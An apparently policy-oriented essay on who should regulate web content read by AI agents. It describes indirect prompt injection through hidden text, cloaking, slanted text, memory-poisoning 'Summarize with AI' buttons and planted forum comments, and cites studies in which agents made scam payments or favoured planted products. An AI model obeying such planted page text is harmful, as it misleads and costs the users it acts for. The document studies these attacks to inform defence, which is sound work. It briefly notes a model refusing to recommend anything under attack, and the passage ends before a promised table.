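# Who should set the rules for web content that AI agents read

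## What AI agents read on the web and how it can be used to steer them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions for a user, such as browsing, filling in forms or paying. It has to read web pages to do this, and most web pages come from people the user has never met. Some of those people want the agent to recommend their product, ignore a rival's or reveal its user's data, and they can write their pages to steer it toward doing so.

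Agent developers, the companies that build and supply agents, respond by training the model to resist suspicious text and putting filters around it. Another remedy is to set rules for what a web page may present to agents and what happens to sites that break the rules. Search engines, browser makers, standards bodies and regulators could all set such rules. They would have to start with agent-readable content, which is everything on a page or site that an agent takes in, whether or not a person would see it.

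### How an agent takes in a page

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe an agent as a hybrid of a language model and the ordinary software around it. In a web agent, the software fetches a page and turns it into input for the model. The model picks the next step, such as clicking or typing something, and the software carries it out. The cycle then repeats with the changed page.

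A web page arrives as HTML, a text file that mixes content with code. A browser builds a tree of elements from the file, applies style rules that set position, colour and visibility, runs any scripts, and displays the result. Most people see only this result, but an agent may get any of four versions of the page.

An agent can read a page as raw HTML, which includes everything the site sent but is bulky. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a single form field for a parcel's weight that took more than 100 lines of HTML. Developers pay for model input by the token (a word or part of a word), so sending whole pages gets expensive.

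An agent can also read extracted text, which takes less computing to process. A small program strips out the page's code and keeps the words, which are often enough for an agent that only has to look something up.

Agents can also read the accessibility tree, a summary of the page that browsers already produce for the screen readers blind people use. It lists each element's role (button, link, heading), name and state. *Region4Web* (2026) describes the usual procedure: the agent's software requests the tree from Chrome, drops entries that have no content, and writes each remaining entry as one line with a number, a role, a name and a value. This reduces the weight field to a few lines. To press a button, the model only has to give its line number.

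The last version is a screenshot, which the model examines as a picture. This comes closest to human browsing, and the agent has to scroll to see the whole page. *Build agent-friendly websites* (Kulikowski and More), Google's guidance to site owners, describes screenshots as slow and expensive to analyse and better used as a backup. It adds that modern agents combine several versions, using the tree and the code to list what they can click and the picture to understand the layout.

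How an agent reads a page affects what it does there. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test site with a button that appeared only when the mouse pointer passed over a panel. Only two of the six agents they tested clicked it. One of these reads HTML and the other relies on the accessibility tree. The researchers class the remaining four as mainly vision-based.

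Developers also have a reason to give their agents more of a page's code. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared HTML with the accessibility tree and found that the more capable models it tested completed more tasks with HTML, while weaker ones often did worse. If this pattern holds for newer models, better agents will read more of the content that people don't see.

### One shop page, followed through

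Suppose a user asks an agent to find a waterproof jacket under £100 from a shop that accepts returns, and the agent opens a product page at an outdoor shop. The table shows who receives which part of the page, assuming the developer passes on each version without further cleaning.

| Part of the page | Person | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Extracted text | Raw HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
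| Name and price of the jacket | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Customer review further down | yes, after scrolling | yes, after scrolling | yes | yes | yes |
| "No returns on sale items", as lettering inside a banner picture | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Spoken label on the Buy button | only with a screen reader | no | yes | no | yes |
| White text on a white background | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
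| Paragraph that a style rule switches off | no | no | normally no | yes | yes |
| Programmer's comment in the code | no | no | no | no | yes |

An agent working from extracted text never receives the notice about returns, so it may buy a jacket that its user can't send back, even if no one tried to deceive it. The last three rows show where the shop can also write things for agents that its human customers won't notice.

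Text that sighted people don't see is weak evidence of bad intent, because some of it has honest uses. The label on the Buy button, for example, is there for blind customers. OpenAI's *Publishers and developers FAQ* advised site owners to add more such labels because the agent in the Atlas browser used them to interpret pages. (OpenAI has since withdrawn the browser, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*.)

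For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions for AI readers in it, five hidden and one visible. His text extractor dropped two of them, the code comment and the description attached to an image. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text, including a paragraph hidden by a style rule and a line of white text on a white background. A person reading the page would have learned that the service cost £52, while the model received both that price and a request to tell the user that the service was free.

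Saxton put his question about the bins to the agents in his home system by three routes. Each time they gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single page in one person's set-up. Saxton calls such a refusal "a behaviour, not a control" and doesn't rely on it, since the next page will use different words.

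### Why a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Saxton planted an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions placed in content an agent reads, which the agent may mistake for its user's. Older computer systems had a similar weakness, and engineers mostly fixed it by giving commands and data separate channels. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of the telephone network, where callers could once whistle control tones down the line. This stopped working when a new standard moved the control signals to a channel that callers couldn't reach.

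Databases have a comparable defence against SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs it. A site prevents this with a parameterised query, which passes the surname to the database as data, which the database never executes.

A language model has no such slot. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request for a jacket and the shop's page as one sequence, and everything in that sequence can affect the prediction.

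Developers usually use special markers to divide the text a model processes into roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) lists these as the developer's rules, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, and "tool" output, which includes web pages. Training makes the model tend to give text in the tool role less authority, but the markers are themselves only more input, and the tendency can fail. The paper attributes this to role confusion, in which the model treats low-ranking text as if it came from a higher-ranking role. In its tests, the degree of confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that markers, role labels and written warnings help but don't create a hard security boundary.

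Blocking suspicious phrases won't solve the problem either, because, as David C points out, attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find a complete fix like the one parameterised queries provided for databases. His argument is based on how present models work, and the survey still lists stronger separation as an open line of research, including blocks of input that a model could read for information but that could never change its goals or permissions.

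Better separation would only partly remove a further difficulty, which is that an agent can't ignore every instruction on a page. If the shop asks customers to choose a size before they add the jacket to the basket, the agent should choose a size. Saxton came across something similar on a real site, where a software vendor's documentation included an instruction for any AI reader to fetch an index file first, which may well have been good advice. Whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on whose interests the instruction serves and whether it fits the user's request, and neither may be clear from its wording.

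### Hidden instructions, cloaked pages and slanted text

The invented shop could try to steer the agent in three ways. It could hide an instruction from customers, for example in white text that tells AI readers to recommend this jacket over any other. *AI Agent Traps*, an SSRN working paper released in March 2026 by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, collects evidence that this can work. In one experiment it cites, instructions inserted into the code of 280 web pages changed models' summaries in 15 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In another, simple injections partly diverted agents in up to 86 per cent of scenarios, though the attackers achieved their full goal much less often. Both experiments date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. Anyone could also write a visible injection into the customer review, where both people and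 agents would read it.

The shop could also leave its normal page clean and send agents a different one. This is called cloaking, and it works by choosing which version of a page to send based on who the visitor seems to be. Criminals have long used it to show security scanners a harmless page and people the real one. When agents are the target, people get the harmless page. The agent's version could simply list a different price, without any hidden text or instructions, and a user who opened the page to check would find nothing wrong.

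Cloaking depends on recognising agents, which Kang and colleagues found easy under test conditions. They recorded the timing of requests, technical details of the connection, and mouse and keyboard activity for six agents, 30 human volunteers and three conventional crawlers (programs that collect pages in bulk). With data from a complete visit, their classifier told the agents from the people, and from one another, without error. After only three requests it was much less accurate, scoring a little over 60 per cent on a combined measure of misses and false alarms. The test covered one purpose-built site, and none of the agents was trying to pass for a person. To help sites protect their content from unwanted scraping, the researchers suggest a harmless entry page where a site can identify a visitor before deciding what to serve, though a site could also use such a page for cloaking.

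Slanted text is the remaining method, and it requires no tricks with the code. The shop calls its jacket the industry standard, opens with a glowing comparison and leaves out the weak zip. People and the agent see the same text. Franklin and colleagues cite studies in which wording, order and the stated author of a text changed models' judgments even though the substance stayed the same. In one, shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. Kim and colleagues also distinguish injected instructions from malicious data that contains no command, such as a false value that ends up in a payment. Site owners have commercial reasons to write content that AI systems will mention, cite or recommend. This practice is called generative engine optimisation, and much of it is ordinary marketing.

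Enforcing a rule against these methods requires different evidence for each. An inspector can find hidden text by comparing a page's code with what the page displays. An inspector can detect cloaking by fetching the page twice, once as an agent and once as a person, as long as the site doesn't recognise the inspector. Slanted text has no second version to compare, so the inspector has to judge the words.

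In one small test, giving an agent a screenshot as well as the page's accessibility tree did not reduce how often injected text misled it. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) ran the test on a simulated calendar site. The agent was misled in 9 of 104 trials with the accessibility tree alone and in 11 of 105 with a screenshot added. The test used one older model and was too small to detect a modest benefit.

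### What "AI Agent Traps" proposes for the web

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks into six classes by the part of the agent's work they target. Content injection traps target perception and include hidden text and cloaking. Semantic manipulation traps bias the agent's reasoning, for example through slanted wording. Cognitive state traps plant false material in its memory or reference documents, and behavioural control traps make it take actions such as sending out private data. Systemic traps exploit many agents reacting alike, as when a fake financial report sets off a wave of selling. Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to mislead the person supervising it. The evidence is uneven across the six classes. The Decoder, in *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, quotes Franklin as writing that every type has a documented proof of concept, but the paper itself describes the systemic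 and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical.

The paper is mainly a classification, and its ideas for the wider web fill a single paragraph. It proposes standards and verification protocols for websites to declare content meant for AI, and reputation systems that would score the reliability of domains by their record of hosting malicious material. It also proposes that agents give explicit citations, which they might be required to do, so that users can check where a claim came from.

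The paper calls hardening individual agents "likely insufficient in isolation". It doesn't argue the point at length, but the obstacles it describes explain why. Good traps resemble ordinary persuasion, and the harm may appear long after the agent has read the page, so traps are difficult to detect across the whole web. It is also hard to trace a bad output back to the page that caused it, so the culprit may face no consequences. Attackers also adapt to each new defence. Slanted text seems to me the strongest case for the paper's view, because it contains no outside command for a hardened agent to refuse.

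None of the three proposals would be enough alone either. A dishonest shop can declare its content as easily as an honest one, so a declaration is only as reliable as the verification behind it. A specialist who works on SmartScreen, Microsoft's service for blocking dangerous sites, raises a problem with domain scores in *AI Injection Attacks*, a post on his personal blog, text/plain. He notes that reputable sites carry comments, advertisements and snippets from elsewhere, any of which could contain an injection. Citations help a user who reads before acting, but they help less once the agent has paid. A cloaked site can also show a user who follows the link a different page from the one the agent read.

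### Who controls what today

Site operators, the people or companies that control what a website serves, have the most direct power. The jacket shop writes its own HTML and decides which version each visitor gets. It can also use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages, or block automated visitors outright. Kang and colleagues cite measurements showing that AI crawlers often disregard robots.txt and that only 2 per cent of the 10,000 most popular sites actively block them.

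The customer review is different because the shop didn't write it. Reviews, comments and posts by visitors are user-generated content, and the platform that hosts them decides what people may post, how they may format it and what moderators take down. User-generated content makes up much of what an agent reads on a large marketplace or forum.

Search engines influence which pages an agent finds. They can rank a page lower or remove it from their results, but this doesn't affect an agent that already has the page's address. Network providers such as Cloudflare relay traffic between sites and their visitors, and can challenge or block automated visitors on behalf of many sites at once.

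Browser makers build the accessibility tree. They also separate websites by origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port, so that one site can't freely read another's data. Their blocklists stop known phishing and malware sites, but the SmartScreen specialist doubts that such a service would recognise a site carrying out prompt injection today. Browser makers can also propose new channels between sites and agents. Chrome for Developers' *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* promotes WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a site offer agents defined functions, such as a product search, so that they don't have to work out which buttons to use. Chrome is testing WebMCP with live websites.

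Agent developers choose which version of a page the model receives, how the software marks and filters it, and what the agent may do without asking its user. They do not control what a website publishes. Some companies have several roles. Google, for example, runs a search engine, makes a browser and supplies an agent.

Standards bodies are organisations in which companies and others agree on technical specifications. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the specification for robots.txt, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the accessibility guidelines. Adoption is voluntary, and *Building Browser Agents* reports that many commercial sites don't fully meet the accessibility guidelines, mostly because their developers never put in the extra work.

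Unlike standards bodies, which can only make recommendations, regulators can forbid a practice, demand records and impose penalties. They can do so only within their own territory, though, and the shop, the agent's developer and the user may be in three different countries. Franklin and colleagues add that the law hasn't yet settled whether the agent's operator, the model's provider or the domain's owner is liable when a hijacked agent commits a financial crime.

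## Why no single company can fix the problem alone

When the outdoor shop steers an agent into recommending its jacket, the shop keeps the profit from the extra sales. The user gets a worse jacket, an honest rival loses a customer, and the agent's developer loses some trust if anyone notices. The developer, a search engine or the shop's network provider could act against the shop. But whichever company acted would have to pay for the work, and much of the benefit would go to other companies and their users.

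Sellers are stuck as well, because even if they all prefer a market without manipulation, no single seller can create one by staying honest.

### Why sellers manipulate when they would all earn more by staying honest

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, studied sellers who compete for a language model's recommendation. They published 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news sites, and hid instructions to the model on some of them. Then they asked two public AI search engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to choose among them.

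When two similar invented cameras competed, Bing recommended the one with the hidden instruction 2.5 times as often as the other. Without the instruction it always recommended both, so the attacker gained by making Bing recommend the rival less often. The researchers also tested invented cameras against real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0 per cent of the time without an attack and 59.4 per cent with one, slightly more often than the real ones.

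They then varied how many of four competing sellers attacked. An honest seller got more recommendations by joining in, no matter how many rivals were already attacking. But as more sellers joined, all of them were recommended less often than when nobody attacked. Claude 3 Opus, the model used in the Perplexity tests, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks at once.

Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by making a certain choice, whatever the others do, but when they all make it, they end up worse off than if none of them had. In this invented example with two shops, the figures are monthly earnings in thousands of pounds.

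| | Rival stays honest | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop stays honest** | 50 each | shop 30, rival 65 |
| **Shop manipulates** | shop 65, rival 30 | 35 each |

Manipulating its page raises the shop's earnings from 50 to 65 if the rival stays honest, and from 30 to 35 if the rival manipulates too. The rival faces the same choice, so both shops manipulate. Users then get poor recommendations and stop using the agent, which leaves each shop with 35. Each shop would have earned 50 if both had stayed honest.

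### How large a penalty would have to be

A penalty can reverse this choice if, on average, it exceeds the gain from manipulating. The shop gains 15 by manipulating when its rival is honest and 5 when its rival also manipulates, so an expected penalty above 15 makes honesty the better choice in both cases. An expected penalty of 10 would stop the second shop from copying the first, but the first would still gain by manipulating.

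The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Manipulation brings in 15, so if inspectors catch one manipulator in ten, the penalty has to be above 150, which is three months of honest earnings, for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

A single agent developer would struggle to impose this, because its main sanction is to stop recommending the shop. Suppose its agents bring in a fifth of the shop's honest earnings. The shop would then lose 10 a month if dropped, so the ban would have to last more than 15 months. If every company that sent the shop customers dropped it at once, just over three months would be enough. Search engines have the same limitation. Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge* reports that Google has treated attempts to manipulate its AI answers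 as spam since June 2026. However, Google can only penalise a site in its own results.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat an outright ban as the extreme case of a penalty, one so large that nobody would risk it. They think penalties and payments suit commercial platforms that already charge for what happens on them. They point out that decentralised systems often have no central authority to enforce either. The open web is closer to a decentralised system than to a commercial platform.

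Shops might also restrain each other, since they compete month after month and can retaliate. Hu (2025) models this as a repeated game in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*. Suppose each of the two shops stays honest at first but, once the other cheats, manipulates in every later month. A shop that cheats first gains 15 that month and loses 15 in every later month, because both shops then earn 35 instead of 50. Honesty can therefore last if the shops value next month's earnings at least half as much as this month's.

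Cooperation only works if each shop can see what the other is doing. Hu's model assumes that it can, which Hu acknowledges is the best case, since real sellers see rankings and citations but not their competitors' methods. Hidden text and cloaked pages make cheating even harder to spot.

Hu also finds that making attacks less successful can encourage them, which matters for developers who rely on hardening their own agents. Suppose a developer improves the agent in the two-shop example so that each attempt works only half the time and a failed attempt changes nothing. A shop that cheats alone now gains 7.5 on average instead of 15. But when both shops cheat, they also do less damage and each earns 45 on average, so retaliation costs a cheat only 5 a month instead of 15. The loss from retaliation has fallen by two-thirds, while the gain from cheating has fallen by only half. To stay honest,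 the shops must now value next month's earnings at 60 per cent or more of this month's.

An outside penalty doesn't have this drawback. Once the temptation falls to 7.5, an expected penalty just above 7.5 is enough, half the earlier figure. Hardening agents and penalising sites therefore work better together, even though different companies may have to do them. This is theory, and real sellers may behave less predictably.

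### What later tests found

Nestaas and colleagues tested models that are now long outdated. They also told the search engines to search only the researchers' own site, which an ordinary shopper wouldn't do. A smaller check without that restriction also worked. Newer studies find a similar dilemma, but their estimates of how much sellers can gain differ.

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash with lists of ten products, mostly skincare, each containing one well-known brand and nine invented ones. When all the specifications were identical, the models picked the well-known brand every time. Chu and Hou then added claims of authority, such as made-up clinical evidence, to the descriptions of some invented brands.

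| Invented brands making authority claims | How often the models chose the well-known brand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 19.8% |
| 3 | 55.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% |
| 9 | 93.8% |

A brand did very well when it was the only one manipulating the models. When all nine brands made the same kind of claim, the models mostly ignored it and went back to recommending the familiar brand. The researchers' measure of a manipulating brand's benefit fell from 0.802 to 0.007. Refusing to manipulate was still unsafe, because brands that refused received no recommendations in the tests.

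Like other slanted text, these descriptions contained no instructions for a filter to catch. Chu and Hou conclude that this version of the dilemma may need market-level rules, since each brand's text can look like normal advertising. They estimate that authority claims have about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars in customer ratings or a 15 per cent price cut. That effect would matter most between products that are otherwise similar.

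*C-SEO Bench* (2025) reports less alarming results. It tested methods for rewriting pages to appeal to AI search engines and found most of them largely ineffective. Conventional search optimisation, which gets a page placed higher among the sources the model receives, worked much better. The gains again shrank as more sites adopted the methods. Sellers face a dilemma only if they gain from manipulation, so the problem depends on which techniques work against which models.

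It is also unknown where competition on the open web would settle. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this research, makes this point about Nestaas and colleagues' experiments. It recommends testing each technique with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of pages using it, because an early adopter's gain can disappear once everyone uses the technique.

### What manipulation gains in practice

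Some ordinary companies are already trying to influence what AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies. Typically, a company offered a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a message already filled in. The message asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If this worked, the assistant could favour the company in later conversations about other topics.

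All 31 were real businesses, in fields including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that make it about as easy as installing a plugin. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and reports that several behaviours people had seen earlier no longer worked. Still, even a model that could perfectly separate web pages from user requests would take a button's instruction for a request, because it arrives in the user's own message box.

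In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a Cornell Tech preprint, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured what a seller could gain from one short comment. They studied research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the web addresses that three open-source agents retrieved led to user-generated content. The agents kept retrieving the same few forum threads and videos for differently worded questions, so a seller could choose a page to target without knowing what anyone would ask.

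The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. They intercepted each agent's search results and inserted into one frequently retrieved page about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. This let them test the attack without changing the live web.

| Agent | Altered page reached the agent | Report named the planted product (all runs) | Report named it (only runs where the page reached the agent) |
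|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The preprint's headline range of 38 to 51 per cent comes from the last column. The middle column is a better guide to what a seller could expect, because it includes the runs where the page never came up. In another test, with 460 questions about medical supplements, 10 per cent of the agent's reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

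Commercial products may do better or worse than the three agents tested, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. The researchers couldn't attack closed systems without publishing false material on the real web, so they could only count those systems' citations. User-generated content supplied 12.1 per cent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 per cent of those from OpenAI's equivalent.

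Zhang and colleagues also tried several defences. A common filter looks for garbled text, but the planted sentences were more fluent than real comments, so it would have removed the real ones instead. Blocking user-generated sites stopped the attack, and the researchers' quality score dropped only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. However, they warn that blocking also removes honest advice, and they consider the score a poor measure of that loss. Blocking might still be reasonable for subjects such as medicine, where a false recommendation can do serious harm.

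Criminals have tried to get agents to pay them directly. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which reached the trade press in July 2026, describes two live scam sites that the security company found and tested. The first posed as software documentation and hid text telling agents to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a closed test environment with 26 models. Four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

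The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two of the 26 models judged it legitimate. GPT-5.4 did so when it saw the fake site alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it saw only the fake site. No model was fooled when Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site. Whether an agent is fooled therefore depends partly on what else it has read.

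Zscaler found payments to the first scam's cryptocurrency wallet, but they were larger than the amount the site asked for, so they don't show that a real user's agent fell for the scam. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that he suspects the scammers keep their prices between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. Few victims would pursue a $3 loss, and a developer would have little reason to investigate one, but a scammer who took $3 from each of thousands of agents could still make thousands of dollars.

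### Why each company does less than it could

A developer that discovers the fake documentation site can immediately block it for its own users, but the site stays online and other companies' agents can still find it. To protect those agents too, the developer would have to share its evidence or get the site taken down. This takes staff time and might reveal that its own agent was fooled, while its competitors' customers get much of the benefit. The developer might understandably do no more than block the site for its own users.

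Microsoft found links aimed at ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok as well as its own Copilot, but its filters protect only users of its own services. It published the search queries it used so that other organisations' security teams could look for similar links, but nothing obliges companies to share such information.

Each company also sees only part of what attackers do. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes separate reports that Google and the security firm Forcepoint published in the same week. Google drew on a store of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, which left out social media. Microsoft looked at links in email. A campaign that used a web page, a social network and an email link might look minor to each company. Zhang and colleagues add that nobody has the labelled collection of planted and genuine comments that a developer would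 need to train a cheap detector.

Forum moderators also do work that benefits agent developers. After a draft of the Cornell Tech preprint came out, moderators of supplement forums on Reddit said people were already planting such recommendations there, and the moderators changed how they moderate. Each planted comment they remove makes several companies' agents safer, but the forum has to do the work and may also lose some honest posts that look suspicious.

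Agents can share a weakness too, because many run on the same few models. A company that builds on someone else's model takes on its flaws and usually can't retrain it. In Zscaler's payment test, the agent, its tools and the scam site stayed the same, and whether the agent paid depended on which model it used. A scammer who finds text that works on a popular model can try it on every agent that uses that model.

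*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) compared Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as shoppers and found that they gave the same products very different market shares. If most shoppers' agents used one of these models, a seller could write for that model and ignore the rest. A mix of models makes this harder. When Chu and Hou used their most aggressive authority claims, an invented brand won 100 per cent of the time with Gemini and 92.5 per cent with GPT, but only 8.8 per cent with Claude. But no developer is responsible for keeping the market mixed, and each will choose the model that suits its own product.

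The same applies to search. All three Cornell Tech agents got their results from Google through the same service. Two of them had 37 frequently retrieved pages in common, so one comment planted on a shared page could reach both.

Finally, some sites have reason to give agents a bad experience. Marketplaces make money from advertisements and the order in which they list products, and *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* raises the possibility that agents will weaken both sources of income. A shop that charges more than its rivals may also prefer customers who don't compare. Without planting any instructions, such a shop can put the delivery charge in a picture, like the jacket shop's notice about returns, or turn agents away. An agent can take its user to another shop, but this puts little pressure on a marketplace the user can't do without.

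A site may also have good reasons to block automated visitors, even though doing so makes agents work less well. Reddit blocks simple automated requests, so the Cornell Tech agents got search snippets of about 25 words instead of whole discussions. When the researchers supplied full threads from an archive, the attack became only slightly less effective on two agents and no less effective on the third. Better access would not have solved the problem here, but a developer couldn't have obtained it alone anyway.

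### Whether competition between developers would solve it

Perhaps none of this needs new rules. A developer whose agent keeps buying bad jackets should lose customers to one whose agent doesn't, so every developer has a reason to build a more resistant agent. Models have improved. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which some businesses tried to manipulate customers' agents. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often sent all the payments to the manipulator. Newer leading models mostly resisted, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had some trouble with strong injections. In Zscaler's test, 22 of the 26 models didn't pay.

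A company might also improve sellers' behaviour by changing what it rewards. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) simulated a platform that rewarded pages for facts their sources supported and penalised signs of manipulation. Page authors made more substantial rewrites and kept about the same exposure, and the platform's answers improved. This is the best evidence here that one company can help on its own. But the simulation had only one platform, whereas a real shop writes the same page for many agents and will keep the manipulative text if it still works on enough of them.

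Competition also depends on customers noticing which agent serves them better. A customer whose agent buys a jacket can judge that jacket but doesn't know about the better ones the agent passed over. Research reports are no easier to judge, because a manipulated report would look like a normal one with an extra recommendation. Zhang and colleagues found that manipulated and clean reports on the same question were more alike than clean reports on different questions within the same topic.

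*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem mathematically. In its model, a user's agent compares offers from several platforms, and each platform can exaggerate how well its offer fits the user. The agent learns an offer's true value only if the user consumes it. If the agent keeps no record of past exaggeration, one possible stable outcome is that every platform claims a perfect fit and the agent chooses no better than at random.

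Keeping a record helps, but the number of purchases needed to guarantee a benefit rises in proportion to the number of platforms. In a simulation based on Amazon data, users with record-keeping agents still did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform. The model covers platforms, not agent developers, but people choosing between agents have a similar difficulty because they can only judge the agents they have tried and the products those agents bought.

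Customers do notice speed, price and refusals, and competition on these may lead developers to make agents less safe. In the Cornell Tech study, checking every retrieved page with a language model would have required 33 to 61 per cent more model calls, so an agent that skips these checks will be cheaper and faster. Claude 3 Opus arguably acted sensibly when it refused to choose among several attacking pages, but a shopper may prefer a rival agent that recommends a camera.

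Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which two companies send agents to negotiate a contract, and sensible choices by each leave both worse off than they could have been. Each does best by using a cheap model, and one also adds a tool that checks market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. Both get a payoff of 3.90. With stronger models and no tool, they would have received 3.91 and 4.23, but neither can reach that result by changing only its own agent.

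If a platform bans the tool, the two companies' combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, even though both still choose cheap models. The company that wanted the tool gets slightly less, 3.85 instead of 3.90, so it would have a reason to oppose the ban.

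## Deciding what counts as manipulation

Before anyone can penalise a site for manipulating agents, they have to define manipulation. Inspectors need a definition they can check against evidence, and an honest shop needs to know what it may publish. Drafters could start from what agents and people each receive, from whether the text gives orders, or from what happens to the user. This gives three candidate rules:

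- The same-content rule: a site must give agents the same content it gives people.
- The instruction ban: a site must not publish instructions addressed to AI agents.
- The deception ban: a site must not publish content that is likely to deceive an agent to its user's cost.

### The same-content rule

An inspector enforces this rule by comparing the versions of a page that people and agents receive, but many differences are innocent. A shop's page changes with its stock, its advertisements and the visitor's location, so even two people can get different pages. The inspector would have to visit several times as a person and several times as an agent, then compare the facts that affect a purchase, such as the price and the return terms.

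Read literally, the rule would outlaw most of the web, since nearly every page comes with text that people don't see. This includes labels for screen readers, descriptions for search engines, and the technical notes, called headers, that a server sends before the page.

The rule would cover most of the injections that researchers have found so far. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of injections and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 87 per cent were invisible to people, mostly because they were in headers, comments and other places that browsers don't display. Of the others, only 236 were visible to visitors, and most of the rest had disappeared by the time the researchers checked.

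However, a seller could get around the rule by putting the text where people can see it. People and agents see the same text when a customer review contains an injection or a page makes false claims.

### The instruction ban

This ban is easier to enforce because an inspector can apply it to a single stored copy of a page. But it can be hard to tell an instruction from a discussion of one. When Google searched an archive of the public web for injections, most of what a simple search found was harmless, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each suspicious passage, and people reviewed the results. Khodayari and colleagues checked whether each of their 31,206 matches worked as an instruction to a model or only described or quoted one, and they confirmed about half.

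Even a perfect detector would find instructions that hardly anyone wants to ban. A robots.txt file consists of instructions to automated visitors. The software vendor in Saxton's example told AI readers to fetch its index, and WebMCP would let sites describe how agents should use their functions. Google also found authors asking AI systems to add relevant context to summaries, a practice it considers benign. Help Net Security gives the example of text instructing AI systems to tell users to check the facts themselves.

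A seller can escape the ban by turning an order into a claim. Instead of telling agents to recommend its jacket, the shop writes that mountain guides recommend it. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases that try to replace the model's task outright, so they would have missed most of the subtler attempts. Text of the outright kind made up 99 per cent of their cases, but that doesn't show that subtler wording is rare.

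### The deception ban

This ban addresses the harm to users most directly, and it requires the most evidence. An inspector has to show that the content gives agents a false impression, that an agent would probably act on it, and that the user would be worse off as a result. For the jacket shop, the inspector would have to find out whether the mountain guides exist, run agents on the page with and without the claim, and compare the jackets they choose.

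What counts as manipulation will depend on the agent, because the claims of authority that Chu and Hou tested worked far better on some models than on others. The people drafting the rules would have to decide which agents an inspector should use.

The ban could also punish honest sites. The shop that put "No returns on sale items" inside a picture misled any agent that read only text, but it may never have thought about agents. Drafters could require proof of intent, as Google does in its definition of cloaking. According to Search Engine Journal, that definition covers only sites that intend to manipulate rankings and mislead users. But intent is hard to prove, and a dishonest shop could claim that it misled agents by accident.

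The ban doesn't cover harm to anyone other than the user. If hidden text makes an agent choose one of two equally good jackets, an honest shop loses a sale even though the user is no worse off.

### Six cases

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, provided a useful test case in 2026. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes publishing an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their hot dog eating. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

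The table applies the three rules to Germain's article and five other cases.

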